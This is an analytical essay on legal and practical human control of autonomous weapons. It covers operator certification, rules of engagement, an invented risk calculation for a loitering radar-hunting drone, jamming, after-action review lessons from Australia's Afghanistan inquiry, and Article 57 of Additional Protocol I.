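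An Army general described the difficulty to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Examiners could test for this by planting false alarms, but they would need many of them, for the same statistical reason that weapon trials need many runs. An operator who catches ten out of ten could still, at the 95% confidence bound, be missing about one in four. Lowering that bound to one in twenty would take 59 false alarms without a miss, and an operator given that many in one exam would come to expect them. It would be better to spread them over months of simulated watches, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that security staff check.

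This method does not work for a drone that attacks out of radio contact, because its operator receives no alarm to question. Examiners can still test the decision to launch. They might give an officer thirty proposed missions for the radar drone, ten of them outside its conditions of use in ways that are not obvious, and see which the officer refuses.

### Certifying the weapon instead

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) that people who must make life-and-death decisions under time pressure, with too much information, are very far from having meaningful control. Cummings calls such control "illusory" and proposes "meaningful human certification" of the weapons themselves instead. The aim is to divide work between people and machines so that together they make fewer mistakes than people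 make alone. Cummings thought in 2019 that autonomous weapons could already hit fixed, well-mapped targets reliably, but that the technology was not ready for changing surroundings.

The Patriot cases support this criticism of human control better than they support the remedy. Patriot had been in service for nearly twenty years by 2003, but its classification criteria were still wrong for Iraq. A certificate would have helped only if it had been specific to that war, in which the skies were crowded and the enemy had few types of missile.

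Certification of the weapon could also cover the operator's role. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an American policy proposal, calls for certification before a contract is awarded, because the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. For example, if a maker claims that a person can supervise its drone, Defence could ask it to guarantee that the operator will have a camera image and thirty seconds before each strike. Examiners could then show trained operators that image for thirty seconds and count how many wrong strikes they stop. If they stop very few, more training may not help, and Defence would have to change the drone or stop counting the operator as a safeguard.

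## Rules of engagement and deployment

Even a fully qualified operator of the radar drone needs orders to know whether to launch it. The lawyers' conditions of use set a minimum distance from civilian airports, a maximum flight time of 40 minutes and a maximum ratio of civilian to military radars. These conditions do not bind anyone in the field until a commander turns them into orders.

Some of the lawyers' conditions are easy to convert into orders. The distance from an airport becomes a line on a map, and the 40 minutes becomes a timer setting. The ratio of civilian to military radars is much harder, because an operator standing beside a launcher cannot count the radars along a coast. An intelligence officer has to count them beforehand, and the commander then has to name the areas that qualify and set an expiry date for the approval. If the order just repeats the lawyers' wording, probably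 nobody will do that work.

### Who issues the orders

The Chief of the Defence Force issues the rules of engagement for an Australian operation. They are enforceable orders, unlike doctrine, which is only guidance. The Australian Delegation's *International Humanitarian Law and Targeting* (2002), a paper for an earlier group of CCW experts, describes rules of engagement as the parameters for the use of force and notes that they reflect government policy as well as law. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *ADDP 3.14 Targeting* (2009), they must be at least as restrictive as the law and may be more so. For example, they might forbid attacks within 20 kilometres of a neutral country's border for diplomatic reasons, even on a radar that IHL would allow Australia to destroy.

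The Chief can add a more detailed targeting directive. It lists the targets that forces may attack, those under restriction and those they must never attack. It also sets the method for estimating civilian harm and the level of risk each commander may accept. If the expected civilian harm exceeds a national threshold, or the strike could cause political trouble, the commander must seek approval at the national level. The Chief may ask the defence minister for guidance on particular targeting questions.

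Subordinate commanders adapt these documents to their own operations. Staff condense the rules into "orders for opening fire" for soldiers and into cards that aircrew strap to a knee. Aircrew read the card and apply it to what they can see. For an autonomous weapon, someone has to enter the same limits as settings, and the reliability of those limits depends on the component that enforces them.

| Limit | Invented order for a loitering weapon | What enforces it after launch |
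|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Attack only two listed types of mobile radar | Recognition software, with its error rate |
| Area | Search only the valley north of the river | Satellite navigation, unless the enemy interferes with it |
| Duration | Stop searching after one hour | A clock |
| Number of engagements | Attack one target, then return | A counter |
| Supervision | Attack only while an operator can watch and intervene | A radio link and the operator's attention |

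Limits on target type are among the least dependable limits on autonomous weapons, though they get most of the attention in debates. A time limit will end a search on schedule even if the software mistakes every vehicle for a radar. Yet the 2009 doctrine's list of topics for a targeting directive does not include how long a weapon may search or how many targets it may attack. Ordinary weapons seldom need such limits, because a pilot or gunner decides on each attack. Sanders asks for more detailed orders for autonomous weapons, and these could sensibly start with search time and number of engagements.

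Geographic limits on a weapon are only as reliable as the map data they depend on. The Australian Department of Defence cites the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in the former Yugoslavia in 1999 as a warning. The Americans meant to hit a military procurement office about 300 metres away, but used an unsuitable method to work out its coordinates. They checked for off-limits buildings nearby, but several databases still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. A drone using the same data would have avoided the old address instead of the embassy. Three days before the strike, an intelligence officer realised that the intended building was a block away from the target, but because of a communication failure, nobody stopped the attack.

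### Putting a commander's intent into settings

Soldiers usually receive the purpose of an order as well as its limits. For example, a commander might order them to destroy radars in a valley so that rescue helicopters can fly through and leave by six o'clock. If the helicopters leave at four, a sensible lieutenant will stop looking for radars, or at least ask whether to continue. A loitering weapon will keep searching until its time limit expires, because its instructions don't include the reason for the search.

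Some parts of an intention are fairly easy to program. Backstrom and Henderson's *New capabilities in warfare* (2013) cites an American design for a small attack drone that could pass over a tank as a low-priority target and keep searching until it found a mobile missile launcher. Engineers can specify such a ranking in advance, and they can set the search to end at a fixed time or on a signal that the helicopters have left. It is much harder to list every other event that would make the search pointless, such as a local ceasefire or the capture of the radar crews.

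The Australian Army's research centre has addressed this subject. The special issue that Assaad and colleagues edited includes "Digitising the Commander's Intent", by Lieutenant Colonel Adam Hepworth and Professor Hussein Abbass. A commander who cannot express a purpose as a setting can either keep a person in contact with the weapon or make the search so short that the purpose is unlikely to lapse before the search ends.

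### The six steps, before and after launch

The ADF is meant to use its six-step targeting process for all its attacks. The table follows Ian Henderson's version of the process and shows how the work might be divided if the loitering weapon searched the valley without supervision.

| Step | What people do before launch | What the weapon does afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Locate and observe the target and its surroundings | Study the valley and its usual traffic | Finds a particular vehicle |
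| 2. Assess whether the target is a lawful military objective | Conclude that two types of radar are lawful targets | Classifies the vehicle as one of those types or as something else |
| 3. Take feasible precautions to reduce harm to civilians | Choose the area, the hour and the size of the warhead | Applies any precautions its designers built in, such as holding fire if a second vehicle is close |
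| 4. Assess whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive | Estimate the harm at a typical radar site | Applies a fixed limit, if it has one |
| 5. Fire the weapon | Launch it | Attacks the vehicle |
| 6. Keep watching, and cancel or suspend the attack if the assessment changes | Nothing yet | Responds only to changes that its sensors and software can recognise |

People still contribute to most of the steps, but they judge a type of vehicle in a type of place and leave the individual vehicle to the weapon. Sari similarly describes target selection in military doctrine as a process that gradually narrows a pool of candidates. In the valley, people narrow the pool from everything on the ground to two types of radar within a certain hour, and the weapon selects from what remains.

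The fourth step changes the most. A commander can estimate before launch that destroying a radar on an empty hillside would endanger nobody else. But if the radar has stopped beside a bus, the weapon can at best apply a rule such as "do not attack within 50 metres of another vehicle". That rule would protect the bus, but it would also protect a radar parked beside its own supply truck, and it would not protect a family sheltering in a ditch. The weapon cannot weigh the radar's military value against the danger to those people, as a person could.

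The ADF already makes some of these judgements in advance. For a planned target, a legal officer writes an assessment specific to it, and staff formally estimate the likely collateral damage. For targets that appear too late to plan, legal officers provide whatever advice is practicable. In air interdiction, where aircrew attack enemy forces on the move, legal officers brief the crew before take-off but do not advise on the specific targets it then attacks.

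This precedent partly supports Australia's case, because it shows that commanders can sensibly authorise attacks on targets that nobody has yet found. But the lawyers brief the aircrew so that the aircrew can apply the rules themselves when they see a target. With an autonomous weapon, software takes the place of the aircrew being briefed.

Even when a person makes the decision, their orders may not yet cover the situation. An article on The Cove describes a hypothetical Australian commander who has ninety seconds to authorise a strike in an operation with a partner country. Nobody has written doctrine for the situation or settled which country's standard applies. The commander improvises a way to verify the target, and the strike goes well. The article rightly attributes this to luck, since another commander might improvise a worse method.

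### An invented search for mobile radars

Suppose a loitering weapon is searching for radars mounted on trucks. Crews often switch the radars off and drive away, so the weapon uses a camera as well as a radar receiver. It carries several small missiles, so it can attack more than once. On average, six civilian trucks enter the search area each hour, and the weapon mistakes 0.5% of them for radar trucks. These figures are invented.

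Over eight hours, about 6 × 8 = 48 civilian trucks will enter the area. The expected number of wrong attacks is

6 × 8 × 0.005 = 0.24.

An average of 0.24 does not mean a 24% chance of a wrong attack, because some searches would produce two or more. If the trucks arrive at random and the weapon's mistakes are independent, the chance of no wrong attack is e^(−0.24), or about 79%. The chance of at least one is therefore

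1 − e^(−rate × time × error) = 1 − e^(−0.24) ≈ 21%.

Over one hour, the expected number is 0.03 and the chance is about 3%.

| Length of search | Expected wrong attacks at 6 trucks an hour | Chance of at least one | Chance if 12 trucks enter each hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.03 | 3% | 6% |
| 2 hours | 0.06 | 6% | 11% |
| 4 hours | 0.12 | 11% | 21% |
| 8 hours | 0.24 | 21% | 38% |

Shortening the search reduces the risk considerably, and by much more than limiting the number of engagements does. If the weapon had to stop after one attack, it would still have a 21% chance of hitting a truck in eight hours, unless it found a real radar first. The limit would only prevent mistakes after the first, and the chance of two or more is about 2.5%. The limit would be far more valuable if mistakes came in groups, because a weapon that mistakes one truck in a convoy for a radar will probably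 make the same mistake with nine identical trucks behind it.

To use the formula, the commander needs to know how many civilian trucks will enter the area during those hours. A daily average isn't enough, because an average of six trucks an hour could mean an empty road at night and twenty trucks an hour on a market morning. The commander also needs an error rate from tests in similar conditions.

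The risk of a wrong attack also depends on whether the 0.5% error rate applies to each truck or to each look at a truck. Suppose the weapon looks at every truck ten times and each look carries an independent 0.5% chance of a mistake. The chance of mistaking a given truck rises to about 4.9%, and the chance of at least one wrong attack in eight hours rises to about 90%. In practice, repeated looks at the same truck would tend to give the same answer, so the true risk would be lower. Still, a commander who read a per-look rate in the test report as a per-truck rate could badly underestimate the danger.

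The commander also needs to know what the search is likely to achieve. A 21% chance of hitting a civilian truck might be hard to justify if nobody has seen a radar in the valley for a week. It would be easier to justify if a radar there was guiding missiles at aircraft full of wounded people. The formula covers only the risk to truck drivers, so the commander still has to compare that risk with the military benefit.

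It is less clear whether the law requires a commander to include such mistakes when weighing civilian harm. In 2002 the Australian Delegation thought it "probably undecided" whether proportionality involves assessing the risk of weapon malfunctions or human error. That uncertainty may have mattered little when nobody could quantify the risk. A commander given a figure of 21% by Defence's own testers would find it much harder to leave the risk out of the assessment.

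### When traffic doubles after activation

Now suppose the commander launches the weapon for eight hours, and after two hours fighting elsewhere diverts traffic into the valley. Twelve trucks now enter each hour. The expected number of wrong attacks becomes

(6 × 2 × 0.005) + (12 × 6 × 0.005) = 0.06 + 0.36 = 0.42,

and the chance of at least one over the whole search rises from 21% to about 34%. The error rate may well rise too, because people fleeing a battle pile furniture and water tanks on their trucks, and the testers may never have shown the software anything similar. If it doubled to 1% for the last six hours, the chance would be about 54%.

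The commander's estimate was correct for the traffic at launch, the weapon is working as well as it did in testing, and nobody has disobeyed an order. But unless someone can contact the weapon, it will search for six hours under an approval that its commander might no longer give.

The designers could reduce this problem by having the weapon count the vehicles it detects and stop attacking if too many arrive. This would be useful, but the limit is hard to choose. If an average of six trucks arrive each hour, more than eight will arrive in about 15% of hours by chance alone, so a limit of eight would often stop the weapon needlessly. With a higher limit, the weapon would stop needlessly less often but take longer to detect a real change in traffic.

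Shorter searches also help, but only if the staff check the road before renewing the approval for each one. Eight one-hour searches carry the same total risk as one eight-hour search if the traffic and the error rate stay the same, but they give the commander seven chances to notice the diverted traffic and cancel the next launch.

The Canberra Working Group, whose principles E-International Relations published, recommended that greater risk to civilians should require more immediate approval from a higher level of command. The targeting directive could apply this by letting a battalion commander approve searches with up to a 5% chance of a wrong attack and reserving riskier ones for the task force commander. But the battalion commander could then approve eight one-hour searches in a row, each with a 3% risk, and bring the total risk to 21% without higher approval. The directive should therefore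 also limit the total risk for an area over a day or a week.

The group also compared the pre-mission checks for three kinds of military aircraft. With an ordinary bomber, the authorising officer signs the aircraft out to its captain, and the crew walks to it. With a remotely piloted aircraft, the crew walks to the control station. The list for an autonomous aircraft adds checks that someone has programmed the engagement criteria and confirmed the backups. It ends with the authorising officer's signature because there is no crew. After that, anyone who wants to change the decision must be able to reach the aircraft.

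### What supervision needs

Supervision gives people a chance to correct mistakes after launch. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019, CCW expert group paper WP.7) draws on civilian experience with autonomous machines. A supervisor must understand the situation and have both enough time to intervene and a way to do so, such as a communications link.

The supervisor of the loitering weapon would need to see more than a box labelled "radar" around a vehicle. A wider view of the road might show that the vehicle is in a queue of farm trucks. A mobile radar with its antenna folded may look a lot like a crane, so the supervisor might also want to know whether the vehicle had recently transmitted a radar signal.

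A supervisor has little time to intervene during an attack. Suppose a missile takes 20 seconds to reach a truck, the picture arrives two seconds late, and the missile can no longer turn away in its last three seconds. The supervisor then has 15 seconds to understand the picture and act. That may be enough for an alert person watching one weapon, but probably not if the same person is watching four and two attack at once. Orders on supervision should therefore limit how many weapons one person may watch.

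Designers have built weapons with this kind of control in mind. Fire Shadow, a British loitering munition, had an operator who could divert it or abort its attack and send it back to circling, according to a 2008 description cited by Backstrom and Henderson. The reasons for aborting included danger to friendly forces, a conflict with the rules of engagement and the prospect of excessive collateral damage. With this ability, a person again carries out the sixth step of the targeting process. In 2002 the Australian Delegation likewise told the CCW's experts that real-time intelligence might lead forces in the field to cancel or suspend an attack.

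If a supervisor stopped nine out of ten wrong attacks in the invented search, the chance of hitting a civilian truck over eight hours would fall from 21% to about 2.4%. Given the experiments on automation bias, that success rate is probably optimistic, and the actual rate would have to be measured in tests with real operators. Even a supervisor who stopped only half the wrong attacks would reduce the risk about as much as halving the length of the search.

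The ICRC calls supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate "absolute minimum requirements" for countering the unpredictability of autonomous weapons. It adds that the design must permit timely intervention, but that "even that is no panacea". It mentions the problems of automation bias, poor situational awareness and the "moral buffer", the sense of distance people can feel from an act when a machine carries it out. In September 2026, states agreed on weaker wording, which calls for a means of stopping the weapon only where feasible.

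### What jamming takes away

A weapon that hunts air-defence radars will often fly where the enemy is trying to jam its communications. Jamming may block the picture sent to the operator, the operator's commands or both. If it blocks only the commands, the operator can watch the weapon attack a truck but cannot stop it. If it blocks only the picture, the operator can still call the weapon back but has to guess when to do so.

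If the link fails completely after two hours of the supervised search, the expected number of wrong attacks is 6 × 2 × 0.0005 = 0.006 for those two hours and 6 × 6 × 0.005 = 0.18 for the remaining six. The chance of at least one wrong attack over the whole search is therefore about 17%, close to the 21% for an unsupervised weapon. A commander who approved the search because supervision kept the risk near 2.4% should also have worked out the 17%.

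Without a communications link, the supervisor cannot veto an attack, and headquarters cannot update the weapon when traffic doubles, friendly troops enter the valley or the enemy agrees to a ceasefire. Headquarters also cannot learn what the weapon has already attacked, so it may launch another one at the same targets.

The effect of jamming depends on what the weapon does when it receives no message. A weapon that may attack unless an operator tells it to stop can still attack when jammed, while one that may attack only while it keeps receiving permission will stop. Requiring continuous permission is much safer for civilians, but it also gives the enemy a simple defence, since a jammer placed beside a radar would protect the radar from every weapon of that type.

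One compromise would be to let the weapon continue for ten minutes after losing the link, but attack only radars that are transmitting. Civilian trucks do not transmit military radar signals, so this would prevent nearly all the mistakes in the example. A radar crew could escape by switching off, but a radar that is off cannot guide missiles at the helicopters. That may be good enough for a commander who mainly wants to get the helicopters through the valley.

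Neither the ADF's 2020 concept nor Defence's published AI policy sets a general rule that a weapon must stop attacking when it loses its communications link. Unless the Chief of the Defence Force settles this in the rules of engagement or the targeting directive, commanders may have to decide before each launch what the weapon will do if the link fails. They should assume that the enemy will jam the link, and approve the weapon's search only if they would accept the risk of it continuing unsupervised.

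## After-action review and the return of lessons to earlier stages

Suppose the loitering weapon returns from the valley having fired one missile at a truck it classified as a mobile radar. The truck was carrying a small crane. In the last stage of the system of control, which the 2019 paper calls After-Action Evaluation, the ADF would have to discover this error and prevent it from happening again.

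The review begins with a battle damage assessment, in which analysts use pictures and other intelligence to estimate what the attack did. If something seems wrong, the unit sends an incident report to higher headquarters, which may order an investigation. Other staff then turn the findings into changes. But if the analysts see a burnt wreck and write "radar destroyed", the process stops there, because nobody has a reason to report an incident.

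The findings can go back to several earlier stages. A damage assessment might show that the warhead throws fragments further than planners assumed, so the next order needs a larger safe distance. An investigation might find that the software confuses a folded crane with a folded antenna. Engineers would then retrain it, and the new version might need another legal review. If the software performed as it did in testing but traffic was unexpectedly heavy, the commander should shorten the next search. If an operator saw the crane and accepted the software's label anyway, instructors can use the picture in training.

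This is the system's feedback loop, but Sanders warns that people in a large system may assume that legal compliance is somebody else's problem. The lesson about cranes could easily get lost this way if engineers treat it as a training matter and instructors wait for new software. The Australian Department of Defence includes after-action evaluation and post-incident reviews among its controls for AI. It also requires Accountable Officers to monitor and report on how risks of unintentional harm are detected and corrected. Its policy does not specify which attacks require a review or what a weapon must record.

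### What the weapon must record

Reviewers need to know what was in front of the weapon, how its software interpreted the scene and what orders it had been given. The unit can keep a copy of any information that exists before launch, but the rest is generated during the flight and may be lost with the weapon.

| Record | What reviewers can learn from it | Where it can survive if the weapon does not |
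|---|---|---|
| Sensor data, such as images and radar signals | What was actually there | With the operator, if the weapon sent it in time |
| Classification and score | Why the weapon attacked | With the operator, if the weapon sent it in time |
| Vehicles the weapon considered and rejected | How often it missed a radar or nearly attacked a truck | With the operator, if the weapon sent it in time |
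| Software version and target list | Which other weapons share the fault | At the launch site |
| Limits in force on area, time, targets and supervision | Whether the weapon stayed within its orders | At the launch site, with any changes sent later |
| State of the radio link and the operator's commands | Whether a person could have stopped the attack | Partly at the operator's station |

The sensor data is the most important part of the log. If the log recorded only the classification, it would show "radar, score 97", and reviewers could not tell that the classification was wrong. Reviewers also need a record of the limits in force to check the attack against the commander's authorisation, as Devitt proposes.

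Many loitering munitions dive on their targets and destroy their own memory in the explosion. A crash-proof recorder would add weight to a small weapon, and someone would have to retrieve it from enemy territory. Transmitting a final picture, the classification and the score before impact is more practical because it needs only a short message. But if the enemy is jamming the link, the message will not arrive, so the attacks that nobody could supervise will tend to leave the least evidence. A second drone could film the target and bring the pictures back, though it would cost more and the enemy might shoot it down.

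### Mistakes that nobody notices

If nobody observed the target, a wrongful attack may look like a success. A burnt crane truck can look much like a burnt radar truck from the air. The driver's family may not know which country attacked him or how to complain.

This can distort the lessons as well as hide individual mistakes. With the earlier invented figures of six civilian trucks an hour and a 0.5% error rate, the weapon would encounter about 1,200 trucks over 200 one-hour searches and wrongly attack about six. If only two of those attacks are discovered, reviewers will calculate an error rate of 2/1,200, or about 0.17%, and may conclude that the weapon makes a third as many errors as the tests suggested. They might then recommend three-hour searches, believing that each still carries only a 3% chance of hitting a civilian truck, when the true chance would be about 9%.

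Feedback only from noticed mistakes can therefore make later attacks more dangerous. Defence could reduce the problem by fully investigating a random sample of attacks, even when the first report looks ordinary.

### Too late for the last attack

Even a good investigation takes time. If the force launches five one-hour searches a day and the investigation lasts 30 days, the force will run another 150 searches with the same fault. On the figures above, the expected number of further wrong attacks is 150 × 0.03 = 4.5. Commanders could suspend the weapon as soon as they receive a credible report, but they would then need another way to protect the rescue helicopters.

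Software has one advantage over soldiers here, because engineers can send a correction to every weapon at once. The correction comes too late for the driver of the crane truck, who might have been saved if a person had looked at the truck before the missile hit. His family can receive only an explanation, an apology and money after the review.

### Australia's record in Afghanistan

The most detailed evidence of how Australian reporting and review work in war concerns soldiers. In 2016 the Chief of Army asked the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force (IGADF), an independent statutory official, to look into rumours of war crimes by special forces in Afghanistan. Major General Paul Brereton, an army reservist and a judge of the New South Wales Supreme Court, led the inquiry. His team interviewed 423 witnesses and reviewed more than 20,000 documents and 25,000 images.

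The IGADF's *Afghanistan Inquiry Report* (November 2020) found "credible information" of 23 incidents in which members of the Special Operations Task Group unlawfully killed civilians, prisoners or others who were out of the fight, or directed others to do so. These incidents involved 39 deaths. The report also found such information of two further incidents in which soldiers treated a person cruelly. It counted 25 current or former ADF members as perpetrators or accessories, and recommended that police investigate 19 people. None of the cases involved a disputable decision in the heat of battle.

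"Credible information" means roughly that there are reasonable grounds to suppose something happened. It is not a finding of guilt. The inquiry also examined allegations in 28 other incidents in detail and found them unsubstantiated. By October 2026 prosecutors had charged two former soldiers, who have pleaded not guilty, according to The Queenslander's *Consequences murky for out-of-control special forces* (2026).

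Brereton also found credible information that some soldiers carried "throwdowns", such as pistols, grenades and small radios, which they placed beside bodies before photographing them. Soldiers probably began doing this to avoid questions when someone they had lawfully shot turned out to be unarmed. Later, soldiers used throwdowns to conceal deliberate killings.

Written reports were also unreliable. Staff routinely embellished them with "boilerplate" language to demonstrate compliance with the rules of engagement, even when the attack was lawful. Legal officers contributed, usually by explaining what a report needed to include, and patrol commanders learned which descriptions headquarters would accept. This feedback improved the reports but not the conduct. If a review checks only whether the log is complete and every score is above the threshold, a weapons maker could similarly learn to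 pass the review without improving the weapon.

### Why the checks failed

The ADF had several ways to check a suspicious death. It could order a quick assessment, appoint an inquiry officer whose questions members had to answer, or send in military police, whose questions members could refuse to answer. Brereton gave seven reasons why these checks failed, and most of them did not depend on anyone intending to hide a crime.

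Commanders trusted their subordinates, hesitated to challenge soldiers who were risking their lives, and wanted to protect them from scrutiny they considered excessive. Officers tended to dismiss complaints by Afghans as insurgent propaganda or attempts to get compensation. A generous interpretation of the rules made it easy to describe someone running from a compound as a fighter. The officers who made quick assessments often looked for evidence to refute a complaint, while inquiry officers were not suspicious enough and lacked some of the forensic skills they needed. Higher headquarters then trusted the results more than was warranted.

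The first description of an event could determine whether anyone examined it. After a soldier reported shooting an Afghan man in self-defence, commanders treated the death as a normal engagement with an armed threat and did not order a quick assessment. When headquarters made one in 2012, it accepted the soldier's account, but noted that the reports lacked enough detail to form a historical record and that an earlier assessment, made while events were fresh, would have been useful. The label "radar" in a weapon's log could also keep an attack from being examined, because it makes the attack look routine.

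In another case, the task group judged the scene too dangerous for military police to visit. The police file contained more than 30 photographs of a dead man close to a weapon, and nothing in their investigation suggested that the killing was unlawful. Brereton thought the decision not to visit the scene appeared justifiable, but reopened the case after receiving other information. If an autonomous weapon struck a target deep in enemy territory by mistake, the site would be at least as hard to visit, and the only pictures might come from the weapon itself.

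A former commander of Australian forces in the region told the inquiry that military police could investigate one killing only if someone first alleged a possible offence. The commander wanted a power, similar to a coroner's, to find out what had happened even when no one had alleged an offence. Such a power would be particularly useful for autonomous weapons, because a software fault may cause a wrongful attack without anyone being suspected of a crime.

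### The second inquiry and the reforms

In October 2026 a second inquiry dealt with culture and command. The IGADF's *Inquiry into the Cultural Context* (2026) concluded that the system of governance, risk and compliance in the special forces had become "largely unreliable" and had given higher command "a false level of assurance". The inquiry had to avoid interfering with criminal investigations, so it gathered little new evidence from witnesses.

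The second inquiry was harder on commanders than Brereton, who had found no failure to take reasonable steps that would have prevented or detected the crimes. The inquiry found it striking how many people knew about parts of the decline and how little anyone did about it. The Queenslander reported that one possible warning was an unusual increase in the number of enemy killed while Australian casualties remained low. Some commanders noticed the figures and the accompanying rumours, but others did not.

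Reviewing totals can therefore expose a problem that is not visible in individual reports. If tests and intelligence suggest that a weapon should attack in one of every ten searches, but it attacks in three, commanders should find out why, even if each report looks correct. The explanation may simply be that there were more radars than expected.

Defence adopted a reform plan after the 2020 report, and a new Office of the Special Investigator began investigating the possible crimes. In 2026, the IGADF still listed nine issues for reform, including clearer command arrangements, more independence for support staff who work inside the Special Air Service Regiment, compliance controls that work, and less secrecy. The inquiry did not know about all the changes under way, so the list does not prove that the earlier reforms failed. But the inquiry described serious misconduct of this kind as a continuing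 risk.

Brereton had also suggested that special forces use official helmet cameras, which he thought might provide more assurance than any other single measure. He recommended that Australia compensate victims' families without waiting for convictions. In *Afghanistan's forgotten victims*, Iain Overton (2026) of the campaign group Action on Armed Violence argues that Australia has failed to do so, and presents this as a warning to Britain's own inquiry.

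### How far the comparison goes

The killings that Brereton examined were deliberate, and some of the people involved lied about them. Reviewing a faulty weapon's attacks could be easier in these respects, because the weapon has no motive to lie and its camera could serve much the same purpose as the helmet cameras he wanted. However, people would still decide what the weapon records, who may see the records and which attacks deserve an investigation. Even without intending to deceive, they could trust a familiar source too much or dismiss a villager's complaint.

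The killings came to light because soldiers passed on rumours to a sociologist who was studying their command, and because witnesses later gave evidence under legal protection. Some witnesses told the truth only after several interviews. But when an autonomous weapon attacks out of contact and destroys itself, nobody on the attacking side has seen the target, so no such witness can come forward.

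## Whether the law allows the judgement to be made in advance

An investigation could establish why the missile hit the crane truck, but whether the attack was lawful depends on what people had to do before the missile struck. Australia's system of control might satisfy the law, even though nobody looked at the truck, if people could lawfully make every necessary judgement at launch. If the law requires another judgement after launch, better testing and training cannot replace it.

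### What Article 57 requires, and when

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations. Those who plan or decide on an attack must also do everything feasible to verify that its objectives are military. They must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as is feasible, and must not launch the attack if they expect the harm to be excessive. Once that decision is made, the attackers must still cancel or suspend the attack if it "becomes apparent" that the objective is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

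The article specifies who must verify and weigh, but not who must cancel an attack. This works well when a bomber crew finds a school bus on the bridge they were about to destroy, because anyone who learns of it and can stop the attack must do so. The wording is a problem for a weapon that nobody is watching, because it is unclear to whom such a fact would become apparent.

Suppose an officer launches a drone with no radio link at ten o'clock to search a road for troop carriers. At ten past eleven, villagers start walking beside one of the carriers, ten minutes before the drone strikes it. On a narrow reading, nobody breaches the duty to cancel, because nobody on the attacking side knows about the villagers. But a force could then escape the duty simply by leaving out the radio. On a broader reading, constant care obliges the force to keep some means of noticing such changes and acting on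 them, where feasible. The broader reading is more convincing, because a two-hour armed search is plainly a military operation, and care has to be constant throughout one.

Norway took a similar view at the CCW expert group's final session, which ended on 4 September 2026. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, Norway accepted that a judgement before activation can be enough, but said this "would not always be the case" because constant care requires reassessment as circumstances change. It argued that whenever the law requires a judgement, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that time, but it did not ask for constant supervision.

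The word "feasible" is open to argument, since a force might show that enemy jamming made any link impossible. The duty to choose weapons carefully would then apply to the decision to launch. If a supervised drone or a crewed aircraft could have done the same job at an acceptable risk, the officer would need a good reason for sending a drone that nobody could stop.

### Whether the attack is the launch or the strike

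Article 49 of the Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". With the drone, the violence comes eighty minutes after the decision, and the definition does not specify whether the attack is the whole search or the strike on one carrier.

If the whole search counts as one attack, the officer can verify at ten o'clock that carriers of that type in that area are military, and can weigh the harm expected over two hours against the overall advantage. Australia's declaration on ratifying the Protocol gives this reading some support by defining military advantage as the advantage from the attack "considered as a whole". If each strike is a separate attack, somebody must have done everything feasible to verify the particular carrier struck at twenty past eleven before deciding to strike it. The officer's decision at ten could meet that requirement,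 but only if the information behind it was still good enough at the time of the strike.

Whether an order counts as one attack or several can change the legal result. Suppose one order launches five drones. Four destroy carriers on empty stretches of road, while the fifth destroys one beside a market and kills ten people, a danger the planners could have foreseen. If the order is a single attack, the ten deaths are weighed against all five carriers, but if each strike is a separate attack, they are weighed against only one, which is much harder to defend. Article 51 of the Protocol already prohibits the most extreme grouping of this kind, bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as one. States wrote that rule with area bombing in mind, but its reasoning also counts against treating a long search through a town as a single attack.

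The wide reading also prolongs the duty to cancel or suspend the attack, which supporters of that reading may not want. If the attack lasts from ten until noon, so does the duty. A government can hardly argue that the whole search is one attack when it weighs civilian harm and then treat the attack as over once the drone has been launched.

According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC told the expert group that people must control the weapon's effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack", which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. It does not claim that the law always requires direct control over the weapon. This standard is sensible, but how much it demands depends on how much one attack may include. A good estimate of the total harm might be enough if the attack is a whole two-hour search, but if it is a single strike, people would need to know far more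 about one carrier.

### Missiles and mines

Probably the simplest argument that advance judgement can be lawful is that commanders already fire weapons they cannot recall. A cruise missile flying 1,000 kilometres at 880 kilometres an hour takes about 68 minutes, and older models cannot change course on the way. If the target is a bridge, a family might drive onto it in that time. Lawyers do not generally regard such a launch as unlawful for that reason alone, provided the planners checked the bridge and reasonably estimated the traffic.

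But the missile's planners know which bridge they are attacking. *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), by the campaign group Article 36, quotes a description of autonomous weapons in which the user "does not choose, or even know" the specific target or the precise time or place of the strike. The group attributes the legal and ethical difficulties to this feature. The officer with the drone has to estimate what it will find as well as who will be nearby, while the missile's planners only have to estimate who will be near the bridge.

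Supporters of advance judgement can reply that some accepted weapons also search for targets, including homing torpedoes and the anti-radar missiles that Australia has ordered. Their searches usually last minutes and take place near a target that a crew has already detected. The comparison therefore supports short, narrow searches much better than long, wide ones.

Mines are a closer precedent, because they may lie in place for weeks before a victim sets them off. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol reports a general feeling among experts that there is an attack whenever a mine directly endangers a person. On that view, the attack happens when somebody approaches, however long ago a soldier laid the mine. This fits the reading that each engagement is a separate attack.

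Governments have also added special rules for mines instead of relying only on the judgement of those who lay them. A 1907 Hague convention requires unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Under the CCW's 1996 protocol on mines, at least 90% of remotely delivered anti-personnel mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. Mines therefore support both sides of the debate, because they show that a weapon can be lawful without human judgement at engagement, but also that governments have found general rules inadequate for such weapons and have agreed on time limits.

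### The people who set up the weapon

Tim McFarland, an Australian legal scholar, argues more broadly in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020) that the law regulates people, and that a weapon's software, however complex, carries out instructions people have given it. In his view, autonomy changes when people make their choices and how they divide those choices among themselves, so lawyers should examine the conduct of those who design, configure and launch the weapon.

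States broadly accept the premise. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's working draft of December 2025, states that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to conflict and individuals, "not on machines". The officer who launches a drone therefore obeys or breaks the law through his or her own conduct, and there is no need to ask whether the drone can obey it.

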